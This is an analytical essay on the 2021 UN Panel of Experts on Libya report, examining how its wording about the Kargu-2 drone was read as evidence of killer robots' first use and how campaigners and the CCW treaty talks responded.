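# The UN Libya report and the claim that killer robots have already been used

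## The claim, the war in Libya and the treaty talks

In March 2021, six investigators working for the United Nations Security Council published a 548-page report on breaches of the sanctions on Libya. In a passage about weapons Turkey had sent to the war, *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues, 2021) states that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small explosive quadcopter made by STM, a Turkish state-owned company.

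An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing the specific target. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Campaigners who want a treaty against them call them killer robots, and most newspapers used that name when they began covering the passage, more than two months after the report came out.

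The common form of the claim is that a UN report showed a killer robot had already killed someone. Few outlets put it that directly. Middle East Eye reported that, according to the UN report, an autonomous drone had fired at fighters fleeing a battle. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) said the incident, if confirmed, would mark the "debut" of killer robots in war. The public broadcaster KPBS (2021) said the investigators had not explicitly reported any death from such a weapon. It also quoted the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, whose much-repeated sentence about a historic first began "If anyone was killed".

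The claim that killer robots have already been used combines three claims, each needing different evidence: that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, that it attacked there without an operator choosing the target, and that it killed someone in such an attack.

Arms investigators can establish whether the drone was in Libya by ordinary means, such as photographs of wreckage, a serial number or a shipping document. Establishing whether a person guided it to its target is much harder, because an operator can steer a Kargu-2 by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision. Kallenborn told James Vincent of The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Wreckage is therefore little help, and an investigator would want data stored on the drone, the orders its crew received, or the word of somebody who launched it. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*,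 by Petra Rešlová, reprints Vincent's article as a teaching case for the Red Cross's online casebook.

Showing that a Kargu-2 killed someone would also require identifying a victim, a time and a place, and linking the death to the drone rather than to artillery. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Even proof that a Kargu-2 had killed someone would not show that the drone was choosing its own targets.

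### The battle for Tripoli

The fighting came towards the end of a fourteen-month battle for the Libyan capital. On 4 April 2019 armed groups under General Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the internationally recognised Government of National Accord. Both sides had foreign backers who sent them weapons in violation of UN sanctions. According to Security Council Report's *Libya* (2021), a briefing on the Council's work, every backer except Turkey denied involvement.

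By the end of 2019 the front had stalled. Haftar's forces held the roads into Tripoli and had the advantage in the air over most of the country. The government had some Bayraktar TB2s, which are remotely piloted Turkish armed drones. These were vulnerable on the ground at the airports of Tripoli and Misrata, and Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, supplied by the United Arab Emirates, could easily shoot them down in flight.

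Turkey signed a military cooperation agreement with the Tripoli government on 27 November 2019 and soon afterwards sent frigates, surface-to-air missiles and anti-aircraft guns. Early in 2020 these cancelled out Haftar's advantage in the air, and Turkey could then bring heavier equipment through the western ports unopposed. Turkish officers also helped to plan operations. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive, Operation Peace Storm. His side retook the western coast in April and had driven Haftar's forces from the outskirts of Tripoli by early June. By July the front ran through Sirte and Jufrah in central Libya, and in October the two sides signed a ceasefire.

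Majumdar Roy Choudhury and colleagues described the Kargu-2 as one of many weapons used during this retreat. They credited Haftar's defeat in western Libya to advanced Turkish technology as a whole, including air defence, signals intelligence, electronic jamming, howitzers, rocket launchers and drones. They did not single out the Kargu-2, a quadcopter, as decisive.

### What the Panel was for

The investigators were members of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. In February 2011, the Security Council imposed an arms embargo on the country, along with travel bans and asset freezes on particular people, and set up a committee to oversee these sanctions. The following month it asked for a panel of eight experts to help the committee monitor them, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011). Six experts signed the 2021 report, most of which concerns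 ships that switched off their tracking signals, cargo flights with false paperwork, smuggled fuel, frozen state funds and foreign fighters.

The Panel's remit extended beyond arms deliveries. The United Nations' *Security Council Committee on Libya Meets with Panel of Experts* (2021) lists violations of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, among the areas of focus when the Panel presented its next work programme in June 2021. But the Panel's job was to find out who had broken which rules in Libya, not to settle what counts as an autonomous weapon or whether such weapons should be legal.

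The UN arms embargo on Libya covers arms "of all types", so sending a Kargu-2 there was a breach whether an operator or software picked its targets. The Panel's job was to show that the drone had reached Libya and, if possible, who had sent it.

The Panel had demanding rules for matters it did set out to prove. It preferred genuine documents, physical evidence and its own on-site observations. Where it could not inspect something, it looked for several independent sources, and it accepted social media posts as evidence only if it could corroborate them. For explosive attacks on civilians, it wanted at least three kinds of source, from a list that included eyewitnesses, outside investigations, death certificates and images of the blast damage. That rule did not cover the people the Kargu-2 supposedly attacked, who were fighters, but one would want roughly that sort of evidence before accepting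 that the drone had killed somebody.

### The campaign and Mary Wareham

When the news broke, activists had been campaigning on autonomous weapons for more than eight years. In October 2012 Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists from a handful of groups to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. They agreed to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. In 2021 it comprised 172 non-governmental organisations in 62 countries, according to *Passing the Baton*, Mary Wareham's farewell as its coordinator. Stop Killer Robots' *Our team* now puts the membership at more than 250.

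Wareham held two posts at once for most of this time, so her statements are easy to misattribute. She coordinated the campaign from its beginning until March 2021 and was also advocacy director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch until 2024, according to her staff profile there, *Mary Wareham*. She had left the coordinator's post by the time the press took up the Libya report, but she still worked on the same cause for one of the campaign's founding members.

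The campaign's founders aimed to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies used them. If the weapons were first used in Libya, a treaty would be more urgent, but it would be too late for a pre-emptive ban.

The campaign wants the law to require meaningful human control, which means that people must understand, limit and decide on each use of force. A Human Rights Watch report for the August 2021 talks said meaningful human control would require operators to understand how a system works and what it might identify as a target. The system would also have to behave predictably and let a person step in after launch, and there would be limits on where and for how long it could operate. The proposed treaty would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, as well as weapons that use sensor profiles to target people.

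### How the Geneva talks work

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It had 125 member states in 2021. One of its protocols pre-emptively banned blinding lasers, which is one reason supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons had some hope of achieving one through the CCW.

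The treaty's members agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. At the end of 2016, the treaty's Fifth Review Conference handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE. Despite its name, the group is open to every member state. It can study the subject and make recommendations, but the member states decide whether to open treaty negotiations. The natural occasion for that decision is the Review Conference, which is held every five years.

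All of these bodies decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal or hold up the others over procedure. Russia stayed away from the GGE's September 2020 meeting, which some delegates had joined online because of the pandemic, and afterwards insisted that the meeting had "no official status". The dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the treaty's annual meeting that November, and states did not agree on dates for 2021 until April of that year.

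The first headlines about Libya came out about a month before the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) began informal talks in 2021. The GGE held those talks online from 28 June to 5 July, then met formally in Geneva on 3–13 August, 24 September–1 October and 2–8 December, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The Sixth Review Conference followed on 13–17 December, and Human Rights Watch said it was widely regarded as the deadline for action.

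Governments disagreed widely over how to regulate autonomous weapons. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Laura Bruun listed the African Union, Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Pakistan among those calling for a legally binding instrument. The United States promoted a code of conduct instead, and Russia held that existing law was enough. Turkey, whose state company makes the Kargu-2, was among the governments that warned, to varying degrees, against regulating too early.

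The talks continued for years after the deadline. In September 2026 the GGE adopted by consensus a report on its latest three years of work. Its chair then presented the report in preparation for the Seventh Review Conference that November, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

### Loitering munitions and the Harpy

After years of meetings, the GGE still had no agreed description of the weapons it was discussing. In 2021 France and Germany inspired a proposal to distinguish fully autonomous systems from partially autonomous ones, but several delegations doubted that this distinction could be a basis for regulation. India, Israel and Russia wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the name, while most others wanted to drop it, arguing that using a weapon can break the laws of war even if it kills no one.

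In an August 2021 statement, which Rešlová reprinted, the International Committee of the Red Cross gave a workable description of autonomous weapons. Once activated, such a weapon applies force when something in its surroundings matches a "target profile", a generalised picture of a type of target. The user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target. The term covers models whose operator picks the target from a video feed and models that find the target themselves. A loitering munition therefore may or may not be an autonomous weapon, and some can be either, depending on the settings for a flight.

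The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s to destroy air defences, is the standard hard case. Troops launch it from the ground towards an area where they expect enemy radar, and it can circle there for up to nine hours, scanning for the emissions of an anti-aircraft system. The long wait matters because radar crews often switch their sets off to avoid giving themselves away. When the Harpy detects emissions, it dives onto the source without anyone having chosen that particular radar as the target.

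The Harpy seems to fit the Red Cross's description of an autonomous weapon, and its manufacturer advertises it as one, but many people in the field just call it a loitering munition. McDonald told The Verge that this was a long-running dispute and attributed it to the shifting line between "automated" and "autonomous" over the decades. Vincent saw a problem with defining autonomous weapons broadly as any machines that attack combatants without human oversight, because that definition would include land mines.

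Kallenborn made a decent argument for treating the Harpy separately. It responds only to radar, and a child walking down the street isn't carrying a high-powered radar. Software that recognises targets from camera images may mistake that child for a soldier. STM's advertising for the Kargu-2 mentions people as well as vehicles among its targets, so this worry applies to the Kargu-2 but not to the Harpy. That is a reason to fear the Kargu-2 more, but it doesn't show that a person chooses the Harpy's targets.

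What could count as a "first" in Libya depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. If the Harpy counts, they had existed for decades before the Kargu-2 was built, and there was one in this war. In their table of arms transfers to the Tripoli government's side, Majumdar Roy Choudhury and colleagues recorded a Harpy on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before their entry for the Kargu-2, and listed both as a "loitering munition".

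## What the UN report says and what it leaves out

Majumdar Roy Choudhury and colleagues discuss autonomous weapons in a few sentences of paragraphs 63 and 64 of their 2021 report. Those sentences are part of a six-paragraph account, in the chapter on the arms embargo, of how illegal arms deliveries had changed the course of the war. The Kargu-2 drone does not appear in the earlier section on attacks that might have broken the laws of war. The summary at the front also leaves out the drone and autonomous weapons generally.

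### The wording of paragraph 63

According to one sentence in paragraph 63, Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aerial vehicles (armed drones flown by remote operators) "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Panel ended the sentence with a further item, "and other loitering munitions".

The "or" in this sentence leaves it unclear which kind of weapon made any particular attack. The Panel probably meant that both kinds took part, although read strictly, the sentence would be true even if Bayraktar TB2s had done all the hunting. People who list two weapons this way usually mean both, and in paragraph 64 the Panel switched to "and", writing that retreating units faced "continual harassment" from armed drones "and lethal autonomous weapons systems". So the Panel did claim that weapons it regarded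 as autonomous had harried these troops, but it did not name the Kargu-2 in that paragraph.

"Such as" makes the Kargu-2 an example of a class, but it is unclear how wide the class is. "Other loitering munitions" could be a separate item in the list of attackers, or it could be a further example of autonomous weapons, which would mean the Panel was applying the diplomats' term to loitering munitions in general. In the Chinese version of the report (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2021), the translators chose the broader meaning, making both the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions examples of lethal autonomous weapons systems. The Panel's list of abbreviations spells out "LAWS" without defining it.

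It matters how broad the class is because the Kargu-2 was not the only loitering munition in Libya. Besides the Harpy, the Panel recorded a Polish model, the Warmate, in April 2020, whose supplier and user it had not identified. If the Panel meant all loitering munitions, its remarks about autonomy might fit the Harpy, which finds radars by itself, better than the Kargu-2.

"Remotely engaged" probably means "attacked from a distance", which has no bearing on who chose the targets. In military usage, to engage a target is to attack it, whether or not the weapon hits. "Remotely" could also mean that a distant operator controlled the weapon, which would count against autonomy, but the translations of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) support the first reading. The French edition has "à distance", and the Chinese edition uses a word for long-range fire.

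The claim that the weapons acted autonomously rests mainly on the report's next sentence. There the report says the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, which gave them "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". If this is right, the weapons could complete an attack with no radio link to a person.

A weapon can attack without a data link to its operator and still not choose its own target. If an operator picks out a truck on the video feed and tells the drone to follow it, and the link then fails, the drone may still dive onto the truck, but a person chose the truck. Many anti-tank missiles work in a similar way. A soldier locks the missile onto a tank before firing and need not guide it afterwards, which soldiers call "fire and forget". The Panel added the word "find", which suggests a weapon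 that looks for its target after launch. That word is the best evidence in the passage that the Panel meant fully autonomous weapons.

A "capability" is something a weapon can do, and "without requiring" a link means only that the weapon could operate without one. James Vincent made much the same point in the Verge article that Rešlová reprinted, writing that it was unclear whether the attacks had taken place without connectivity. The French translation loses this distinction. In it, the weapons "étaient donc réellement en mode d'autoguidage automatique" (really were in automatic homing mode), which is a firmer statement about how they were operating than the English supports. The French also omits the idea of finding a target.

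The English wording still does more than describe a product, because "were programmed" refers to weapons in this war. The Panel did not qualify the phrase with "probably", though it used that word earlier in the same paragraph about another Turkish drone, the Anka. The Panel seems to have believed that autonomous weapons were in use in Libya, but it did not describe any attack in which one of them picked its own target.

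### No date, place or victim

The only date in paragraph 63 is 27 March 2020, the day of Serraj's announcement, so Vincent wrote of an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020. But the Panel placed the attacks on convoys and retreating troops after the breakout from Tripoli, saying only that they happened "subsequently". Haftar's forces were still leaving the Tripoli area in early June, so any Kargu-2 attack could have happened at any point that spring or later.

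The two paragraphs also do not give the location of such an attack, the unit attacked, the number of drones launched or the name of anyone killed or wounded. Since the targets included supply convoys, a drone could have done everything the Panel described and destroyed only vehicles.

The nearest thing to a death toll in the report is the phrase "significant casualties" in paragraph 64. It almost certainly refers to Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, though Vincent took it to mean that harassment by drones and autonomous weapons had caused casualties among Haftar's forces. The preceding sentence ends with the Pantsirs, and the Panel then continued: "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". A Pantsir in that role tracks aircraft with cameras and keeps its radar off, in this case to avoid jamming, so the description fits a missile system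 but not retreating soldiers. In the next sentence, the Panel added that Haftar's units had no real protection from air attack once the Pantsirs were out of action.

The mistake is easy to make, because English speakers seldom use "casualties" for machines, and the UN's translators also disagreed about the meaning. In the Chinese version, the missile system suffers heavy losses. In the French version, "ces forces" lose many fighters, and the translators then had to add "ces systèmes" as a new subject so that the part about cameras would make sense. The Chinese version is better. Some Pantsir crews may well have died with their vehicles, but the phrase doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, because the Panel gave no figure and attributed the losses to armed drones and autonomous weapons together.

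### Where the information came from

The Panel attached a general note on sources, footnote 43, to the heading of the whole six-paragraph account. It lists:

- confidential military sources
- reporting by the UN Support Mission in Libya
- *Turning the Tide in Libya*, a 2020 policy brief by Ioannis Sotirios Ioannou and Zenonas Tziarras for the PRIO Cyprus Centre
- the Panel's own continuing analysis
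- an article by Jason Pack and Wolfgang Pusztai for the Middle East Institute, from November 2020, on how Turkey won the war for Tripoli
- social media commentary

Those sources are reasonable for a short history of a campaign. They range from a soldier who had handled the weapon to somebody posting about it online, and a reader can't tell which of them, if any, knew how a drone's software was set on a given day.

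The sentence about programming has no note of its own, though a few others in the account do. The next sentence, about Turkish equipment jamming the drones on Haftar's side, has a note that reads "Confidential source". Since that note comes at the end of the paragraph, the Panel may have meant it to cover the sentence about programming too. If so, the claim rests on one unnamed source, and nobody outside the Panel can judge that source's position or access to the weapons.

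The Panel may have had evidence that it did not publish. When naming a source would have put someone in danger, it left out the identifying details and stored the material in secure UN archives. It would have had good reason to protect a crew member who described launching a Kargu-2. But the Panel did not say that it had such a witness, and readers would have to trust any claim that relied on one.

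The Panel also had trouble getting information from the people on both sides who knew most. Turkey was among three governments that either did not answer its questions about arms supplies or answered without detail. Haftar's liaison officer joined a video conference in May 2020 but did not reply to the Panel's letters. He was replaced that July, and the Panel could not reach his successors. The Panel visited Libya in late November 2020, months after the retreat. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2022) describes a visit to Benghazi in September 2021 as the Panel's first direct engagement with Haftar's forces since July 2015. The Panel had therefore not visited their side for more than five years when it described the attacks on them.

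### What the Panel recorded about the drone

The evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya is stronger. In its table of arms transfers to the Tripoli government's side, the Panel listed an "STM Kargu-2 loitering munition", named Turkey as responsible and gave 27 May 2020 as the "date identified". That is when the Panel identified the transfer, so the drone could have arrived, and crews could have flown it, earlier. The table lists embargo violations, and an entry does not mean that anyone had fired the weapon.

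The remark in this table giving a confidence level above 80 per cent "based on wreckage imagery" applies to the Anka, which the Panel identified on 19 April 2020 and listed three rows above the Kargu-2. The French and Chinese editions show this clearly, but in text copied from the English edition the remark can become separated from its row and is easy to attribute to the wrong weapon. The Kargu-2's remarks cell is empty, so the table doesn't show that the Panel had pictures of a wrecked Kargu-2.

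For the Kargu-2, the table refers instead to annex 30, a one-page infographic. The Panel explained that its infographics held the details and evidence for major violations, so this page is its evidence for the claim that Turkey had sent the drone. The infographic's heading, like the table, calls the weapon a "loitering munition". The Panel used this neutral term when recording the arms transfer, but used the contested term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" when describing the battle. It did not explain the change. The simplest explanation is that the Panel treated the two terms as more or less interchangeable, which would fit the broad reading of paragraph 63.

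### The military academy and Qasr Bin Ghashir

The Panel could be much more specific about attacks it had investigated. On 4 January 2020 an air strike hit the Tripoli military academy and killed about 30 cadets. The Panel found no sign that the cadets had been taking part in hostilities and concluded that the strike had almost certainly violated international humanitarian law.

Annex 22 of the UN report contains the supporting documents. They include a health ministry statement from the following day, with a toll of 30 dead and 33 wounded, and a technical report from the Tripoli government's defence ministry. The defence ministry's engineers inspected the site and collected fragments, which they identified as parts of a Blue Arrow 7, a Chinese laser-guided missile. They concluded that a drone had fired it. They also recorded the thickness of the concrete and asphalt in the academy's square,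 and attached a list of 26 dead students by service number and rank, with the names obscured.

These documents come from one side in the war, and the technical report that lists 26 dead also puts the number killed at 32. The Panel noted in its main text that other sources gave 26 deaths rather than 30. Because the documents are available, readers can weigh these discrepancies themselves. They can't do the same for the Kargu-2, because there is no casualty figure.

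The comparison is a little unfair to the Panel. The academy was a fixed site in the capital, controlled by a government that wanted the strike investigated. A convoy hit on a desert road during a rout leaves far less evidence, and the survivors were on the side that the Panel could not reach. The Panel also had less reason to investigate the convoy strike, because killing cadets who are taking no part in the fighting may be a war crime, whereas the laws of war generally allow attacks on retreating fighters who have not surrendered.

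A second case is closer in time and circumstances. On the night of 3 June 2020, as Haftar's forces were withdrawing, explosions in and around homes in Qasr Bin Ghashir killed 17 civilians, nine of them from one family. The Panel's images showed beyond question that the area had come under many explosive attacks, but their resolution was too low to identify the type or origin of the munitions, so the Panel named no weapon. It was less cautious in paragraph 63, where it said what the autonomous weapons were programmed to do without explaining how it knew.

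### Later Panel reports

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya did not make autonomous weapons a leading theme of its later work. In the summary of its 2022 report, it wrote that it had found far fewer embargo violations than in 2019 and 2020 and had updated its baseline of the types of arms sent to Libya illegally. The Panel also discussed drones in the summary, but its concern was that armed groups were using cheap consumer models militarily. The chapter on the arms embargo has a separate section on Haftar's launch of tactical ballistic missiles but none on autonomous weapons.

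The summary of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2024) mentions neither the Kargu-2 nor autonomous weapons. It mostly covers armed groups' hold on state institutions and diesel smuggling. The omission is weak evidence either way, because the Panel also left the drone out of its 2021 summary, and a summary of a report several hundred pages long need not mention one model of quadcopter. The Panel did continue to examine Turkish arms deliveries, and Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) lists Turkey among five states that the Panel found in breach of the embargo between October 2024 and February 2026.

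## What campaigners said, and what the treaty talks did

The Panel's report attracted little notice when it came out in March 2021. In May, New Scientist and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers, highlighted the passage on the Kargu-2, and general news outlets soon followed. Many of the reporters who covered the story quoted Zachary Kallenborn, who had written the Bulletin's article.

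Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* is typical of the early coverage. It opens by stating flatly that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya, and only then adds "if confirmed". Axios said it was unclear whether anyone had died, but that the UN experts implied somebody probably had. It also shortened the Panel's phrase to "hunted down and ... engaged", leaving out "remotely", a word that might have led some readers to ask whether there was a remote operator.

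The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), published on 3 June, was more careful. It quoted the Panel's sentence, including its mention of remotely piloted drones, and pointed out that the Panel had not mentioned any casualties from the attack. The United Nations declined to comment and STM did not reply, so the article added expert opinion but no new facts about the attack.

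James Dawes, a professor at Macalester College who had written about autonomous weapons, reached a conclusion close to the campaign's. He told the paper that the world was losing the "race to regulate these weapons". He was more worried about countries competing to build more of them than about the weapons misidentifying targets.

### The campaign's quotation

Stop Killer Robots published a short, undated web page titled *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*. The page uses the coalition's older name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so it probably dates from the same few months as the headlines. The campaign wrote that a UN report "has revealed that autonomous weapons systems have been used in Libya". It quoted the Panel as writing that fighters there were "hunted down and remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2.

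The Panel's words, which Rešlová reprinted, were "engaged by the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". The campaign cut the mention of remotely piloted drones and the "or", so in its version autonomous weapons made the attacks. The Panel had listed them as one of two kinds of weapon that may have made the attacks.

The ellipsis is also in the wrong place. It comes before "by", where nothing is missing from the Panel's sentence, so readers get no hint that the omitted words named another attacker. The campaign also cut "lethal" without marking it, a minor omission. And it mentioned only fighters as targets, though the Panel had also listed supply convoys. That brought the story closer to what the campaign most wants to ban, the use of autonomous weapons against people.

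How misleading the omission is depends on what the Panel meant. If it meant that both kinds of weapon took part, as seems likely, the campaign's version was close to what the Panel believed. But the either-or wording was one of the main reasons to doubt that belief, and someone quoting a document as proof should include wording that casts doubt on the claim.

The campaign was more restrained about the results of the attacks. It wrote that the weapons had been "used", without claiming that they had killed anyone. It called this the first time a UN report had "noted" the use of autonomous weapons, but did not say it was their first use in war.

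The campaign expressed no doubt, though, about whether a person had chosen the targets. It wrote that technology allowing weapons to target people without meaningful human control "is here now and is being used without regulation", and called on states to urgently negotiate prohibitions and regulations. The old page is still on the campaign's website with the quotation uncorrected, but that is weak evidence that the campaign still relies on Libya in its arguments to governments.

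At least one of the campaign's member groups, the Dutch peace group PAX, used the passage in a similar way. In *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, which introduces ten examples of such weapons, PAX wrote that the Panel had found weapons programmed to attack "autonomously". The Panel had written that they did not require a data connection. PAX did explain that soldiers normally control the Kargu remotely, and it asked how the Kargu's users in Libya had kept meaningful human control, without asserting that they had none.

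### Wareham's more guarded comment

Mary Wareham, who by then worked only for Human Rights Watch, wrote in an email to The New York Times that loitering munitions show how human control over life-and-death decisions "is eroding, potentially to an unacceptable point". She also called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons.

In the remarks the paper printed, Wareham did not say that a Kargu-2 had selected its own targets, or that one had attacked anybody. Her argument would hold even if an operator had guided every Kargu-2 in Libya. Ulrike Franke pointed out in the same article that armies had already used loitering munitions in several other wars. If each new model leaves the operator less to decide, there is a case for regulating these weapons whatever happened outside Tripoli.

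This claim is weaker than the campaign's and much safer. But if control is lost gradually, campaigners can't point to an event or a particular day on which governments should have acted.

### Did anyone raise Libya in Geneva?

Campaigners said very little about Libya in their written contributions to the 2021 talks. Stop Killer Robots addressed the informal online discussions on 29 June, less than four weeks after the New York Times article. Its *Statement to the informal discussions on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) cites as grounds for optimism the recommendations submitted by or on behalf of 105 of the treaty's members, and unspecified political changes in "recent months". It warns that autonomous weapons could have devastating consequences for generations, but does not mention Libya, the Panel or the Kargu-2.

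That same week, Article 36, a British group in the campaign, argued for a ban on weapons that use sensors to target people. Ray Acheson (2021), in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence*, summarised the group's appeal as a call to draw the line now, "before anyone gets hurt". That wording is odd if one believes that such a weapon has already attacked retreating soldiers.

Acheson, of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, wrote most of the editorials in the *CCW Report*, a civil society newsletter on the talks. The July editorial says some weapons already use artificial intelligence and sensors, but its examples are systems that intercept missiles or help select targets for drone strikes.

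Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote the newsletter's editorial for 2 August, the day before formal talks resumed. In that piece, *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems* (2021), he was struck that many governments now wanted the same two-part structure, with bans on some weapons and rules for the rest. A month later, in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* (2021), he judged that the year had "transformed" the debate, again because of this agreement. Neither piece mentions Libya, nor does the campaign's own account of the August session, Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* (2021).

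The omission is most surprising where mentioning Libya would have directly answered an opponent's argument. Some governments argued in August that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so nobody could know their risks and it was too soon to prohibit them. A campaigner could have replied that a UN panel had just reported their use. Instead, Acheson (2021), in *Disrupting denialism*, objected that the same governments claimed to be certain of the weapons' benefits, which is a good objection whether or not the weapons exist.

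Supporters of a treaty were also still presenting it as a preventive measure. *Convergence against killer robots* (Acheson, 2021) reports that Palestine, Portugal and Ireland said that arms control nearly always reacts to events, but that this time states had a chance to prevent the harm.

Human Rights Watch (2021) argued along the same lines in a long briefing for the December meetings, which gave reasons for a treaty based on the laws of war, ethics, human rights, accountability and security. The briefing did not mention Libya, even in its 86 footnotes. It said that human beings "have always made use-of-force decisions themselves" and that delegating these decisions to machines would be a dramatic break with custom. The first claim would be wrong if a Kargu-2 had chosen its own targets in 2020.

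Gerry Simpson delivered Human Rights Watch's *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference*, which covered autonomous weapons and incendiary weapons (weapons that set fires and burn people). He could cite an open letter on incendiary weapons signed by healthcare professionals and groups representing more than 750 burn survivors. He had no victims of autonomous weapons to cite, and relied on legal and moral principle. The Libya report would not have helped him much, since the Panel had not identified anyone hurt by a Kargu-2.

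In an early December speech quoted in Acheson's *Good faith and ambition need apply* (2021), the campaign recalled the millions who had suffered from "inhumane and indiscriminate weapons" throughout history, but it did not mention Libya in that appeal either.

There is less evidence about what people said aloud in the meetings. The speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) show that the campaign spoke on thirteen of the twenty days of formal talks and that Turkey spoke ten times across all three sessions. The lists include hundreds of other speeches but give only the speakers' names, so somebody may well have mentioned Libya in passing. No such mention appears in the campaigners' editorials or in Bruun's account of the year's talks.

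Bruun recorded Turkey commenting only on procedure. On 2 December, it joined India and the United States in arguing that a draft political declaration went too far and that adopting it would be premature. Ismail Demir, who ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied the Libya story outside the talks. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that navigation to the target "is also done under human control".

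Campaigners did not explain why they left Libya out, but several reasons are plausible. The evidence was weak, and a Turkish delegate could have challenged it. The GGE needed Turkey's consent for any decision, so accusing it of supplying the first killer robot might have done more harm than good. The campaign was also making progress on the content of a treaty, and an argument over one quadcopter would have taken time from that. It may also have thought that a disputed incident suited a press statement better than a legal discussion.

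### Reporters made the link to the talks

Journalists and outside specialists connected Libya to the negotiations more readily than campaigners inside the talks did. Frank Sauer (2021), who had long taken part in the Geneva process, opened an article on its future by recalling the headlines of May and June, but cautioned that the quadcopter story remained "somewhat unclear". He published the article on the Red Cross's blog on 29 September, in the middle of the GGE's second session.

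The most direct link came from Reuters on 13 December, the day the Review Conference opened. Emma Farge (2021), in *U.N. chief urges action on 'killer robots' as Geneva talks open*, wrote that pressure for new rules had grown "in part" because of the Panel's report. She did not attribute this assessment to a campaigner or a diplomat. She also wrote that the Panel had said the first autonomous drone attack may already have occurred in Libya, but the claim that it was the first came from Kallenborn and the press.

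Farge may have been right that the story added to the pressure. Newspaper readers and ministers could have taken it seriously without any delegate citing it. But other events in 2021 explain the growing support for a treaty at least as well. On 12 May, before most of the headlines, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended legally binding rules for the first time, which Bruun treated as a significant change. In the autumn the campaign and Amnesty International launched an online game and a petition. Acheson gave these some of the credit for increased public attention.

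### No negotiating mandate in 2021

Before the December session of the GGE, its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen, circulated a draft report proposing a new group in 2022 to "negotiate an instrument". The draft did not specify whether the instrument would be a treaty. On 8 December, the last day, a few states used the consensus rule to remove this proposal and nearly everything else of substance. The group ended the year with no recommendation about its future.

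Accounts differ slightly on who was to blame. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) names the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. Simpson listed Israel instead of the United Kingdom. According to Bruun, many delegations regarded Russia's opposition in particular as a major obstacle. Neither campaign group listed Turkey among the main blockers, although it had helped to resist the draft declaration.

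The Review Conference of 13–17 December agreed on a weak mandate after informal consultations. It told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" on autonomous weapons, but did not instruct it to negotiate a treaty. It allowed ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. Sixteen states, including Germany, Italy and Brazil, complained in a joint statement that countries should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

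Human Rights Watch (2021) counted 40 countries that wanted new international law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons. Its arms director, Steve Goose, called the outcome of the talks "a wholly inadequate response". Human Rights Watch again did not cite Libya in its statement on the outcome.

Better evidence about the Kargu-2 would probably not have saved the negotiating mandate. It would have embarrassed any government that still called autonomous weapons hypothetical. But Russia and the United States also argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient, and they could have made the same argument about a weapon already in use. Under the consensus rule, either government could block the mandate alone.

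### The talks after 2021

Human Rights Watch wanted supporters of a treaty to leave the CCW for a forum where no state has a veto, as others had done to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the CCW talks continued. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records two five-day sessions that year, in March and July. By September 2026 the group had a consensus report to send to the Seventh Review Conference.

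According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that nothing in the group's final report should restrict legitimate research, development and industrial activity. The delegate also said that no one should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

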